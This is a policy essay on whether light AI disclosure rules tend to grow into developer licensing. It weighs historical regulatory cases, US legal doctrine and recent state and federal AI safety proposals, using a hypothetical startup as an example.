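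The change came mainly from radio interference and a court ruling. Two stations on one frequency ruin each other's signals, so someone had to decide who could use it, regardless of the law Congress passed in 1912. That act mattered because it was too weak for the job. Once judges held Hoover to its wording, he could no longer keep order, and the resulting confusion gave Congress a reason to pass a stronger law. Opponents of a broad AI regulator often want courts to read its mandate narrowly, but in radio a narrow reading preserved the limit for less than a year.

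The 1912 act may also have shaped the kind of control Congress chose. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that the government could have let people own and trade frequencies, as they do land. An Illinois judge had moved in that direction in late 1926, when he protected the Chicago Tribune's station from a rival whose frequency was too close to its own. Congress instead built on the licensing system it already had, which included an office and a list of stations.

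AI developers don't interfere with one another the way radio stations did. Larkspur can train a model without making anyone else's model worse, so an AI register would lack the technical pressure that forced Congress to act on radio. If licensing follows an AI register, the most likely reason will be an accident or a frightening new capability.

### Recombinant DNA: rules that researchers outgrew

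In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They feared that a laboratory might create a dangerous organism and let it escape. After a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976. These banned a few kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment, and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one. The rules applied to institutions that took NIH money, though companies generally followed them too.

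Many people expected a statute to follow the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months, and in 1977 Congress considered more than a dozen bills, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy to create a national commission for the field. None became law. NIH instead relaxed its guidelines in January 1979 and several times after that. By the early 1980s most routine experiments were exempt or needed only modest precautions.

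NIH loosened its rules mainly because of evidence. Specialists in infectious disease met in 1977 and concluded that the weakened strain of bacteria used in most of the experiments was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Government scientists then put DNA from a mouse virus into such bacteria and found that it infected mice far less readily than the virus itself. Researchers also lobbied hard against a statute. NIH had written the rules as guidelines, so it could loosen them without asking Congress. Ball worried about an agency that could lower a threshold at will, but NIH used the same kind of freedom to remove restrictions.

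NIH had an unusual reason to relax its rules on DNA research, because its main task was to fund that research. An office whose only task is to oversee AI would gain nothing comparable from a lighter rule. The DNA case also shows only that officials may relax a precaution when the feared danger fails to appear. Since Mythos, the evidence on AI has suggested that the danger is growing, and the DNA case is little guide to what officials do then.

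NIH's advisory committee also expanded beyond its original subject, the containment of bacteria. In the 1980s it began to review proposals to treat patients with altered genes, which raised questions of medical ethics. By 1990 researchers needed its approval for the first authorised gene therapy trial in the United States. Carpenter's theory of reputation would predict this expansion, since people had brought a new problem to a body they trusted. But NIH took away the committee's power of approval in 1997, within about a decade of the committee gaining it. NIH ended the committee's reviews of individual trials in 2019, when the FDA was already regulating gene therapy.

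### Encryption: a threshold that went out of date

For much of the Cold War, the United States treated encryption as a weapon. A company that wanted to sell strong encryption abroad needed an export licence, which officials could refuse. In 1992 they agreed to quickly approve exports of mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Netscape sold its early web browser with strong encryption in the United States and weak encryption overseas.

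Computers soon became fast enough to break exportable keys. In 1995 a French student broke one of Netscape's 40-bit keys in eight days using idle time on other people's machines. In late 1996 the government began to allow 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values, if the exporter promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover them. Less than two years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, by which time products that met the export rule were barely worth buying.

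Officials did try to extend their control. In 1993 the White House promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys the government would hold in reserve. In 1997 a House committee approved a measure that would have required encryption sold in the United States to include a means of official access. Both efforts failed. American firms complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals, and in 1999 an appeals court panel ruled that the licensing of encryption source code violated the right to free speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most consumer encryption of any strength after a single technical review.

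This is good evidence against the claim that nobody can take a power back from a regulator. It doesn't test whether a small power grows, because the controls began as licensing. The affected companies were also rich, and their customers badly needed the product. AI developers have similar advantages, although a firm that benefits from a barrier to newcomers may not use them.

The parallel between encryption limits and compute thresholds is closer. A legal limit of 40 bits allowed less security each year because attacks became cheaper, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers more companies each year because training becomes cheaper. Both rules become more burdensome if the number stays the same. The encryption regulator eventually relaxed its limit. Togelius expects AI regulators to extend their rules to smaller models instead, but the encryption case shows that this isn't inevitable.

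Officials relaxed the rules but kept the legal power to control exports, and in 2026 the government used export controls against an Anthropic model.

### Airlines: the regulator that closed

The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) had more power over its industry than almost anyone proposes for AI. From 1938, an airline needed the government's permission for each interstate route, and the Board also controlled fares. In four decades, it admitted no new companies to the group of large national carriers. Larkspur's founders would fear this kind of outcome from a developer licence.

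The case against the Board rested on a comparison with airlines that flew only within California or Texas and so were outside its control. Senate hearings in 1975 showed that these airlines charged roughly half as much as interstate airlines over similar distances. President Carter then appointed Alfred Kahn, an economist who wanted more competition, as the Board's chairman. Kahn loosened its rules and urged Congress to end them. The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 phased out the Board's control of domestic routes and fares, and the Board closed at the start of 1985.

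Kahn is an exception to Ball's assumption that officials look for more to do. But the Board lasted more than forty years, and a small AI company with enough money for 20 months cannot wait that long for reform. The AI industry may also lack an equivalent of the Texas and California airlines. If every leading developer needed the same national licence, nobody could easily show what prices or safety would have been without it.

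Congress abolished only the economic controls, which protected established airlines from competition, and kept the licensing that protected passengers. Airlines still need a safety certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that *Certified Safe* took as its model for AI, and new aircraft designs still need its approval. A critic who expects an AI safety licence to be permanent can therefore cite the same industry.

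### How many federal agencies survive

Individual histories can't show how often agencies gain or lose power, so political scientists have tried counting. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, Kaufman (1976) tested the common opinion that government agencies hardly ever die by comparing the organisations inside federal executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 175 organisations in the 1923 group, 27 (about 15%) had disappeared.

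Kaufman's method favoured survivors. An agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1945 appears in neither of the years he compared, so his count misses it. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen show how much this matters in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (2010), which traced 63 federal organisations created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. More than half lasted no longer than 12 years, and only 16 still existed in 2007. The paper notes that Kaufman admitted the bias.

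Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided the problem by following every agency from its creation. He used the United States Government Manual, an official directory, to list 426 agencies set up between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies and research institutions. By the end of 1997, 251 no longer existed. Lewis gives this as 62%, but the correct figure is 59%, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reported. His data cover about 6,500 years of agency life, so an average agency had a little under a 4% chance of ending in any given year.

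An agency's yearly risk of being ended rose by about two-thirds, for example from 3% to 5%, under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, so an AI office with its own law would be harder to remove than one set up by presidential order.

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that the risk of termination for agencies created since 1946 rose at first and peaked at about five years. Older theories held that an agency was most vulnerable at birth and safer every year after that. Carpenter and Lewis argued that politicians wait because closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo, and they must first learn whether it is competent and loyal. That takes time because most of what they hear about it comes from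 occasional failures.

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science, and abolished it in 1995. The stated reason was to save money, but Carpenter and Lewis report that many Republicans resented the office's expansion into subjects beyond its original charter, such as health care. Ball would expect this kind of expansion, but here it helped bring about the office's abolition.

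These numbers disprove the claim that agencies never die, but they are much weaker evidence that powers disappear. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if it loses its name, location and some of its functions, even when its staff continue much of its work elsewhere. He accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an authority once a law has created it. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for instance, a new board in the Department of Transportation took over its remaining duties.

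An agency's survival is an even poorer guide to whether its powers grew. A count of surviving agencies would record that the Federal Radio Commission ended in 1934, although its successor took over its powers and gained authority over telephones as well. The count would include the FDA but would not show that it had gained a veto over every new drug. An agency could also last a century without gaining any new powers. To test the Trojan horse argument, a researcher would have to read each agency's statutes and record what officials could refuse to allow at different dates.

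### How rarely states remove a licence

In *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, Thornton and Timmons (2015) counted licensing powers that had ended, rather than agencies. They searched state audit records, reports from an association of licensing officials and other sources for cases in which a state had stopped requiring a licence to do a job. They found eight in 40 years, including barbers in Alabama, funeral directors in Colorado and watchmakers in both Minnesota and Wisconsin. Courts rather than legislators ended two of the eight requirements.

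Most of these occupations had little power to resist. Virginia had only four licensed naturopaths when it ended their licence in 1972, and Minnesota had fewer than 100 watchmakers. In four of the eight cases, somebody soon tried to bring the licence back. Alabama stopped requiring barbers to have a licence in 1983 and required one again thirty years later.

Official reviews did little to end licensing. Since the 1970s, about 36 states had passed laws requiring periodic reviews of whether a licence or agency should continue. Reviewers rarely recommended ending a licence, and legislators usually ignored them when they did. Hawaii's auditors recommended at least three times that the state stop regulating barbers and beauty workers, and the legislature refused each time.

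The article borrows the economist William White's explanation of why workers fight harder to keep a licence than they did to get it. A new licensing law usually exempts people who already do the job, so competition falls only gradually as they retire, and incomes rise slowly. If the state abolishes the licence, newcomers can enter at once and incomes fall immediately. An AI licence that automatically covered existing developers would give them the same reason to defend it.

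The significance of eight removals in 40 years depends on how many licences existed. If each of the 50 states licensed 50 occupations, there would be 2,500 licences, and the eight removals would be about 0.3% of them. That strongly supports the claim that licences last, but it doesn't show how many lighter rules turned into licences, which an opponent of AI disclosure rules needs to establish.

Some light occupational rules did grow into licensing. Minnesota began requiring watchmakers to hold a registration certificate in 1943, later replaced this with a licence renewed every year, and repealed the law in 1983. In 1982 Alabama restricted who could use the title "interior designer" but let anyone do the work. It began requiring a licence for the work itself in 2001, and a court struck that law down three years later. About two dozen other states adopted title laws like Alabama's first one.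 When Thornton and Timmons wrote, only Nevada, Louisiana, Florida and the District of Columbia required a licence to practise interior design, so in most places the lighter rule had lasted for decades without becoming a licensing requirement.

Colorado's licensing of private investigators is a closer match to the AI debate. In 2011 the state introduced a voluntary licence, which opponents warned would lead to a compulsory one. Colorado made the licence compulsory in 2015, as they had predicted, but the requirement lapsed in 2021.

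### The problem of famous cases

Drug and radio regulation are well known largely because officials gained so much power. Historians have little to write about a law that required a few reports and stayed that way for fifty years. Lewis similarly observes that people remember old agencies that still exist and forget those that closed, such as the Grain Futures Administration and the US Shipping Board.

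The distortion can be large. Suppose governments set up 200 regulators with no power to refuse anything, and 10 of them later gained that power. A writer looking for dramatic histories will find most of the 10 and few of the other 190, so growth will look normal even though it happened in only one case out of twenty. The selection of retreats is skewed too, because the Civil Aeronautics Board is famous as a rare example of a powerful regulator that closed. Two cases of growth and three of retreat therefore do not show that 40% of regulators grow.

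Less dramatic cases are easy to find. The National Transportation Safety Board has investigated American transport accidents since 1967. It has a strong reputation and plenty of disasters to draw on, the two things that helped the FDA most, yet it still can't order an airline or a manufacturer to do anything. It makes recommendations, and other agencies decide whether to adopt them.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission is a more ambiguous case. A 1933 law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their finances, and after more than ninety years the agency still can't block an offering merely because it is a bad investment. By law, a company's filing takes effect automatically after 20 days. In practice, most companies waive this right and wait for the agency's staff to finish asking questions, because selling shares on a filing that officials have challenged is too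 risky. An AI office that received safety plans before each release could create de facto licensing in the same way.

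## Whether law can hold a regulator to its first mandate

Past regulators gained power either when Congress granted it, as it did for drugs in 1962, or when officials stretched the powers they already had, as Frances Kelsey did by repeatedly extending the review of thalidomide. Since 2022, American courts have become much less willing to let agencies stretch their powers. A defender of early AI rules can therefore argue that a federal safety office could never turn itself into a licensing authority, because only Congress could make it one. That argument is mostly right about an outright power to refuse licenses, but much weaker for smaller expansions of power, and state agencies are subject to different rules.

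### What federal agencies can no longer do alone

Under the major questions doctrine, courts require an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance to show that Congress clearly gave it that power. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in West Virginia v. EPA (2022) to the Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 plan to cut carbon emissions from power stations. The agency had authority to set standards based on the "best system of emission reduction", and it read those words as covering a shift from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court ruled that the phrase was not clear enough to support a plan that could restructure the country's energy market.

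In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to a rule requiring government approval for AI models, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They conclude that no existing agency has the authority to impose such a rule. Their conclusion carries extra weight because they think approval regulation is sound policy and so had good reason to look for that authority in existing law.

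Suppose Congress passes a disclosure law, and the office that runs it announces that Larkspur may not release a model until officials accept its safety plan. Larkspur could sue and would probably win. The doctrine offers less help against an earlier filing deadline or a longer list of questions, because a judge may not consider either change major. According to Mark and Scher, Congress also doesn't have to name the exact policy, as long as the statute makes clear that the policy falls within the agency's authority. A law that told an office to keep dangerous models off the market might therefore let it require approval before release, even if the law didn't mention approval.

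President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers report on large training runs without Congress voting on AI. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence. Nobody had challenged the order in court by the time President Trump rescinded it. Mark and Scher think the act might support reporting of this kind but probably not a ban on publishing weights. A government veto over AI developers would therefore probably need a vote in Congress.

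Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024) made it harder for an agency to expand its powers by reinterpreting its statute. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was permissible. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. If a disclosure law required an "adequate" safety plan, an office might once have announced that a plan was adequate only after officials had approved it, and a court might have let that stand. Today a judge would give the office's view some weight if it was thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. An office that had filed plans for five years without approving them would struggle to explain why "adequate" now required approval.

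The ruling makes little difference where a statute explicitly gives the agency a choice. The version of SB 1047 that worried Ball let officials reset a threshold, and a judge who found similar wording in a federal law would have to conclude that Congress meant to give officials that power.

Slow procedure also restrains a regulator. A significant federal rule can spend up to 90 days with the White House budget office before publication, then 30 to 60 days open to public comment, then up to 90 more days in a final review. An agency needs separate approval to ask ten or more companies the same questions. Mark and Scher say the steps for that approval take 208 days in total, though the steps they list add up to 268. They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from these requirements so that its rules can keep pace with the technology. The exemption would also remove the warning that opponents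 need to fight an expansion. Even without an exemption, agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", and they had issued a third of their rules without advance notice, according to a 2012 government survey that Mark and Scher cite.

### Hearings, code and weights

The constitutional guarantee of due process limits how officials can revoke a licence more than whether they can require one. Mark and Scher find no fundamental right to develop technology, so a court would uphold a licensing law rationally linked to a legitimate purpose. Once a company holds a licence, the government usually owes it notice and a hearing before revoking it. In Bell v. Burson (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a Georgia law that suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident without requiring officials to consider first whether the drivers might be at fault. In an emergency, officials can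 act first and hold the hearing later, as they do when they seize diseased food. Mark and Scher expect courts to extend that exception to a model that poses an imminent danger.

Due process therefore does nothing to stop a disclosure rule from growing into a licence. It also gives more protection to companies that have a licence than to companies that want one. An established developer could claim a legal entitlement to its licence, while Larkspur, applying for its first, would have only an expectation. Congress could weaken the established developer's claim by making licences lapse unless renewed on time.

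The First Amendment offers developers more hope, but the law is unsettled because the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. The 1999 ruling in favour of encryption source code, which the appeals court later withdrew, relied on the fact that programmers use such code to explain ideas to one another. Mark and Scher therefore expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that engineers write to train a model. They doubt that it protects the weights, which are instructions to a machine that nobody reads or discusses one by one. They also expect it to protect text that a person produces with a model, as that person's own speech.

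On this view, research has the strongest protection. An order not to publish a paper about training methods would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, and courts allow one only to prevent "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. The government failed that test in 1971 when it tried to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers. A district court blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

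Release approval would face an easier test. Even if a court treated a model as speech, a licensing scheme could survive if it had clear standards and prompt decisions, let developers appeal to a court, and made the government justify each refusal. Requiring prompt decisions would help Larkspur, since a long wait would hurt it more than the fees. But a court might decide that the rules regulate a model's function rather than speech, and then the scheme might not need all these safeguards. Mark and Scher cite several cases in which courts upheld limits on working code, including code for making untraceable "ghost guns". The First Amendment would probably defeat a ban on publishing research, and perhaps a licence that officials could refuse for any reason, but probably not a carefully drafted licence.

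### What Congress and the states can still do

Congress could still pass a licensing law. The major questions doctrine and Loper Bright concern how courts interpret laws Congress has already passed, so neither would block a new law that clearly requires a licence. The First Amendment and due process do bind Congress, but they mostly affect how a licence works. Congress made the largest expansions of drug and radio regulation through new statutes, which today's courts would probably have allowed.

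State agencies have more freedom, and state legislatures have passed the main American AI safety laws so far. The major questions doctrine concerns powers that Congress gives to federal agencies, and Loper Bright rests on the federal Administrative Procedure Act. California's courts decide how much weight to give a California office's reading of a state statute. Florida's voters ended judicial deference to state agencies in 2018, but courts in some other states still defer to their agencies to some degree. Ball set his story about the teachers' union in California, so Larkspur could not count on the major questions doctrine or Loper Bright, which would be its best protections against a federal office.

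### Fixed thresholds, expiry dates and express bans

A legislature can make up for some of this by writing limits into the first law. For example, a compute threshold that only legislators can change would have removed the power that Ball found in SB 1047. But an office that can't change the threshold may still be able to change what counts toward it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list questions that a definition of training compute has to answer, such as whether to count the computing that produces artificial training data, or the part of a run that a developer repeats after a failure. Suppose that Larkspur's final run takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under a threshold of 10²⁶, and that it used another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate practice problems for the model. If those count, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

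A fixed threshold can also miss highly capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Each such case gives officials a good reason to ask for the power to revise the threshold.

An expiry date is the most direct answer to Clark's ratchet, because the office's powers end unless a majority votes to keep them. Expiry dates have a mixed record. Colorado's compulsory licence for private investigators lapsed, but Congress kept extending the radio commission's one-year term and then made its powers permanent. Legislators can also easily add new powers to a renewal bill, since they have to pass something by a deadline. If the deadline falls soon after an accident, few of them will want to let the law lapse.

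An express ban is a clause stating that nothing in the law allows officials to require permission to build or release a model. With one, Larkspur wouldn't have to rely on the major questions doctrine and could invoke the clause in state or federal court. The wording matters because a licence can go by another name, as it does in pesticide "registration". A clause that forbade officials to refuse, delay or set conditions on a release would be harder to evade than one that forbade "licensing". Neither would prevent de facto licensing. A later legislature could also repeal the clause, but it would have to do so openly. The no-licensing clause in Executive Order 14409 is weaker because a president acting alone can remove it.

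### Covering only the largest companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base regulation on the company than on the model. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Larkspur, which has raised $240 million, would be far below that threshold whatever model it trained. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect legislators to revise a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their technology.

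Their approach also avoids disputes about what counts as a new model. A covered company would regularly report any major new capabilities it had found, and would separately report big decisions made between those reports. The office would then have less reason to ask for the simpler, broader rule that Volokh predicts in his argument about administrative burdens. The law could also cover dangers that don't come from any particular model, such as an employee sabotaging a company's safety systems.

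A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Courts can already treat firms under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think an attempt would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. They worry more that models well behind the frontier could become dangerous, and they admit they have no very good answer. They say strict rules on possessing such models would seriously threaten personal liberty.

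A bigger problem for critics who fear licensing is that a spending limit determines whom an office regulates, but not what it can do to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that their framework could support anything from transparency duties to the operating licences and constant inspections used in the nuclear industry. It might make a developer licence easier to adopt, because the law would already apply to companies. The licence would at first affect only the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan place at the frontier, which can afford it. Larkspur would be exempt until its spending reached the limit or Congress lowered the limit.

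### Private standard-setters

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes moving most of the regulatory work from government to private bodies. A public commission would license several of these bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one and submit to a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer for injuries or losses that its customers caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. A developer that didn't want certification could continue to operate under ordinary law.

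Ball designed the commission to resist the drift he had described a year earlier. It could approve, investigate and remove private bodies, but it would have no broad power to make rules. The statute would also limit it to matters of physical harm and loss of property. A teachers' union worried about AI tutors could still complain to the commission, but the commission could not respond by making rules about homework.

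Developers might all choose the most lenient private body. To discourage this, Ball would have the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the legal protection of every company that the body had certified. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid sharing a body with a careless one. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and the commission may be unwilling to use it if most leading developers have chosen the same body, because revoking the licence would expose all of them to lawsuits at once.

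Certification may not stay voluntary either. Ball expects corporate customers to value it highly, and if they or their insurers insisted on it, a developer would need a private body's consent to do business. Larkspur would be under particular pressure to get certified, because Ball thinks courts would find it easy to hold publishers of open weights liable. A developer can always put tighter safeguards on a model whose weights it hasn't published. He suggests that open models could have their own standards body, which would help if one existed. A legislature could also amend the law to make certification compulsory, as Colorado did with its voluntary licence for private investigators, and the private bodies would then be licensing authorities.

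Legal protection for companies also harms victims, who lose the chance to sue. Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) states that complying with federal rules should not give a company a safe harbour from state law.

### A stop order that only a judge can issue

In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. The bill would go beyond disclosure by letting the government halt a model, but it would divide that power. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. If the evaluators found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

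To stop the model, the department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The draft bars every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

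Under Anthropic's draft, a developer can go ahead with a release unless an official builds a case against it and wins, whereas under release approval the developer has to wait until officials act. The harm thresholds also make the power to stop a release nearly useless to a union or a rival company, since nobody could plausibly claim that a homework tutor, for example, was about to injure 50 people.

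The same features could make the power too slow or too narrow. A cyberattack may be over before a judge has read the papers, and no order can recall published model weights. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading AI laboratories had recently disclosed caused damage or deaths on the required scale, so a judge would have to rely on a forecast. Judges who lack technical knowledge may come to trust the department's experts and sign whatever it sends them. The department would also run the register of evaluators, and developers could not meet a duty to hire one if the register listed too few. Congress could later let the Secretary of Commerce issue the order instead of a judge, with the evaluators and the reporting system already in place.

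Anthropic has a direct interest in the result. It would be one of the regulated companies, and US export controls had already made it suspend two of its models on 12 June 2026. It restored access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. The Commerce Department enforces such controls, so the bar on other agencies would not prevent another suspension. The rule that Commerce must ask a judge might, if it also limited the department's export powers.

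The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says this contradicts the company's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". But Anthropic's June position allowed for preemption by a federal law at least as strong as its own framework, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported. The draft may not be that strong. The June proposals covered a fourth danger, automated AI research that speeds up the others, but press accounts of the draft list only three. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, found it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER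 Act, a rival House bill. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a good reason for Congress to seek advice elsewhere on where to set the harm thresholds, though it doesn't make the court requirement a bad idea.

### One disclosure law, drafted two ways

Suppose Congress passes a law with duties like those in California's SB 53. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, that bill would require developers to publish their safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Congress could word such a law broadly or narrowly.

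The loose draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets the office revise that number. Developers must file a safety plan before each release, "in the form and at the time the office requires", and the office may take "other measures needed for public safety". The law has no expiry date.

The tight draft covers only developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and only Congress can change that figure. A filing counts as complete when it arrives. Private reviewers check the plans, and officials may not refuse or delay a release, or set conditions on it. Only a federal judge can halt a model, applying the harm thresholds in Anthropic's draft. The law expires after six years.

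| What happens | Loose draft | Tight draft |
|---|---|---|
| The office wants to cover smaller developers | It lowers the compute threshold after public comment | Congress must vote |
| Officials want answers before they accept a filing | They can hold the filing until a court tells them to stop | The filing is already complete |
| Officials want to stop a release | They cite "other measures", and a court probably rules against them | They must prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a judge |
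| Congress does nothing for six years | The law continues | The law lapses |
| Congress votes for a developer licence | The licence is lawful if its procedures are fair | The same |

Under the loose draft, Larkspur files a plan for its model of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the office holds the filing for three months while it asks questions. Larkspur's running costs are $3 million a month, so the wait costs it $9 million. A lawsuit might succeed, but if it took a year, Larkspur would spend $36 million of its remaining $60 million before it could release anything. Larkspur answers the questions instead, and before its next training run it asks the office what would be acceptable. Because Larkspur doesn't sue, no judge considers whether the office had the power to hold the filing. If a state had passed the loose draft, Larkspur would be less sure of winning and even less likely to sue.

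Under the tight draft, a large developer files its safety plan and releases its model the same day. Larkspur, a company of forty people, spends far less than $1 billion a year, so it files nothing and publishes its weights without telling anyone. A critic of licensing wants a company that small to have this freedom. But if criminals then use Larkspur's model to shut down a hospital network, the government will have no safety plan on file and no way to recall the weights. The tight draft restrains officials much better than frightened legislators, who could respond by lowering the spending limit, repealing the ban on approvals and creating a developer licence in a single bill.

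## Whether AI safety laws have grown since 2024

Since 2024, legislators have written enough AI safety rules to compare with the critics' prediction. If modest rules tend to grow into licensing, later laws should be higher on the ladder than earlier ones. Two years is a short test, because Ball was writing about the next ten or twenty. Enacted laws are much stronger evidence than bills, since any member of Congress can introduce a bill that has no support.

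### SB 1047 and the division that lawmakers removed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. His original text would have put a new Frontier Model Division inside California's Department of Technology. Developers would have sent it yearly certificates of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury. The division would have had no power to veto models, but it could have published guidance, charged fees and advised the Attorney General about possible violations. The Attorney General would have had to go to court to punish a developer.

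Some critics called this licensing anyway. Their best argument was that the bill forbade developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and no company could know in advance what a court would call unreasonable. A cautious company might therefore wait for a sign that officials were satisfied. Wiener replied that nobody would need a licence, which fits the text, since developers would make the decision themselves and answer for it afterwards. The critics were predicting de facto licensing, and their prediction was never tested because the bill was vetoed.

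In August 2024, legislators removed the division and the perjury penalty, and cut back the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked them to drop the division a month earlier. But the power to revise the thresholds, which Ball had the best reason to dislike, survived. From 2027, it would have belonged to an existing state body, the Government Operations Agency, working with a new Board of Frontier Models. The final text also required a yearly outside audit from 2026, which put it on the audit rung of the ladder.

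After vetoing the bill that September, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. In its June 2025 report, the group favoured transparency backed by independent checks.

### Three states, three rungs

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). The law has no release clause like the one in SB 1047, and it created no new regulator. Developers report serious incidents to the state's existing Office of Emergency Services. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to the law's definitions, but only the legislature can make them. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this requirement before the final vote. SB 53 was thus two rungs lower than SB 1047, and it left out the power to move the threshold.

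New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. The bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would replace much of it with language modelled on California's, and the rewrite removed the release ban. California's modest law had given New York a milder template to copy, whereas the slippery-slope argument predicts that early laws lead to stricter ones.

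Yet the rewritten act also went further than SB 53. It set up an office with rule-making power in New York's Department of Financial Services and requires large developers to register with it. That office is the nearest thing in American law to the agency in Ball's story. The department already licenses banks and insurers, and in 2015 it created a licence for cryptocurrency businesses by regulation, without a new statute. New York's courts would have to decide whether the AI law lets the office license AI developers in a similar way. The act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so nobody yet knows how the office will use its powers.

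Illinois then revived the audit requirement that California had dropped. Its SB 315, passed in 2026, requires annual audits from 2028. In about a year, the three laws went from requiring disclosure to registration to audits, and a critic could fairly say that the Trojan horse argument predicts this escalation.

However, this increase took place across three states, with later states starting from stricter laws rather than expanding an existing regulator. The laws have also only reached the level of regulation that SB 1047 proposed in August 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. If that pattern holds, the laws will become stricter when companies' own practices do. A company that already pays for outside testing has little reason to oppose a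 law requiring it, but no leading developer routinely asks for the government's permission.

Two California measures of September 2026, which began as bills in 2025, concern the people who check AI systems. As introduced, AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state before doing certain audits, and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, who would get some legal protection in return, much as in Ball's plan for private governance. Neither design required developers to have a licence, but a state that chooses the auditors has indirect influence over developers, and more of it if audits become compulsory.

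GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that California, New York and Illinois may shape national policy, because many frontier companies will probably follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. If so, the strictest law in any large state would matter most to those companies. If each of ten large states had a 5% chance of adopting release approval over the next decade, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would adopt it would be about 40%. Legislatures copy one another, so the decisions would not be independent, but a strict rule still has more chances to pass in many legislatures than in one.

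R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* argues that bad rules spread through copying. It cites a 2025 amendment that required large platforms in California to label AI-generated content. Newsom asked the legislature to fix the law before it took effect, but the idea had already spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. The example supports the claim that a first law makes similar laws elsewhere more likely. It offers little evidence on whether those laws become stricter as they spread, and New York's rewrite shows that copying can also make a law milder.

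### A federal bill that would license auditors

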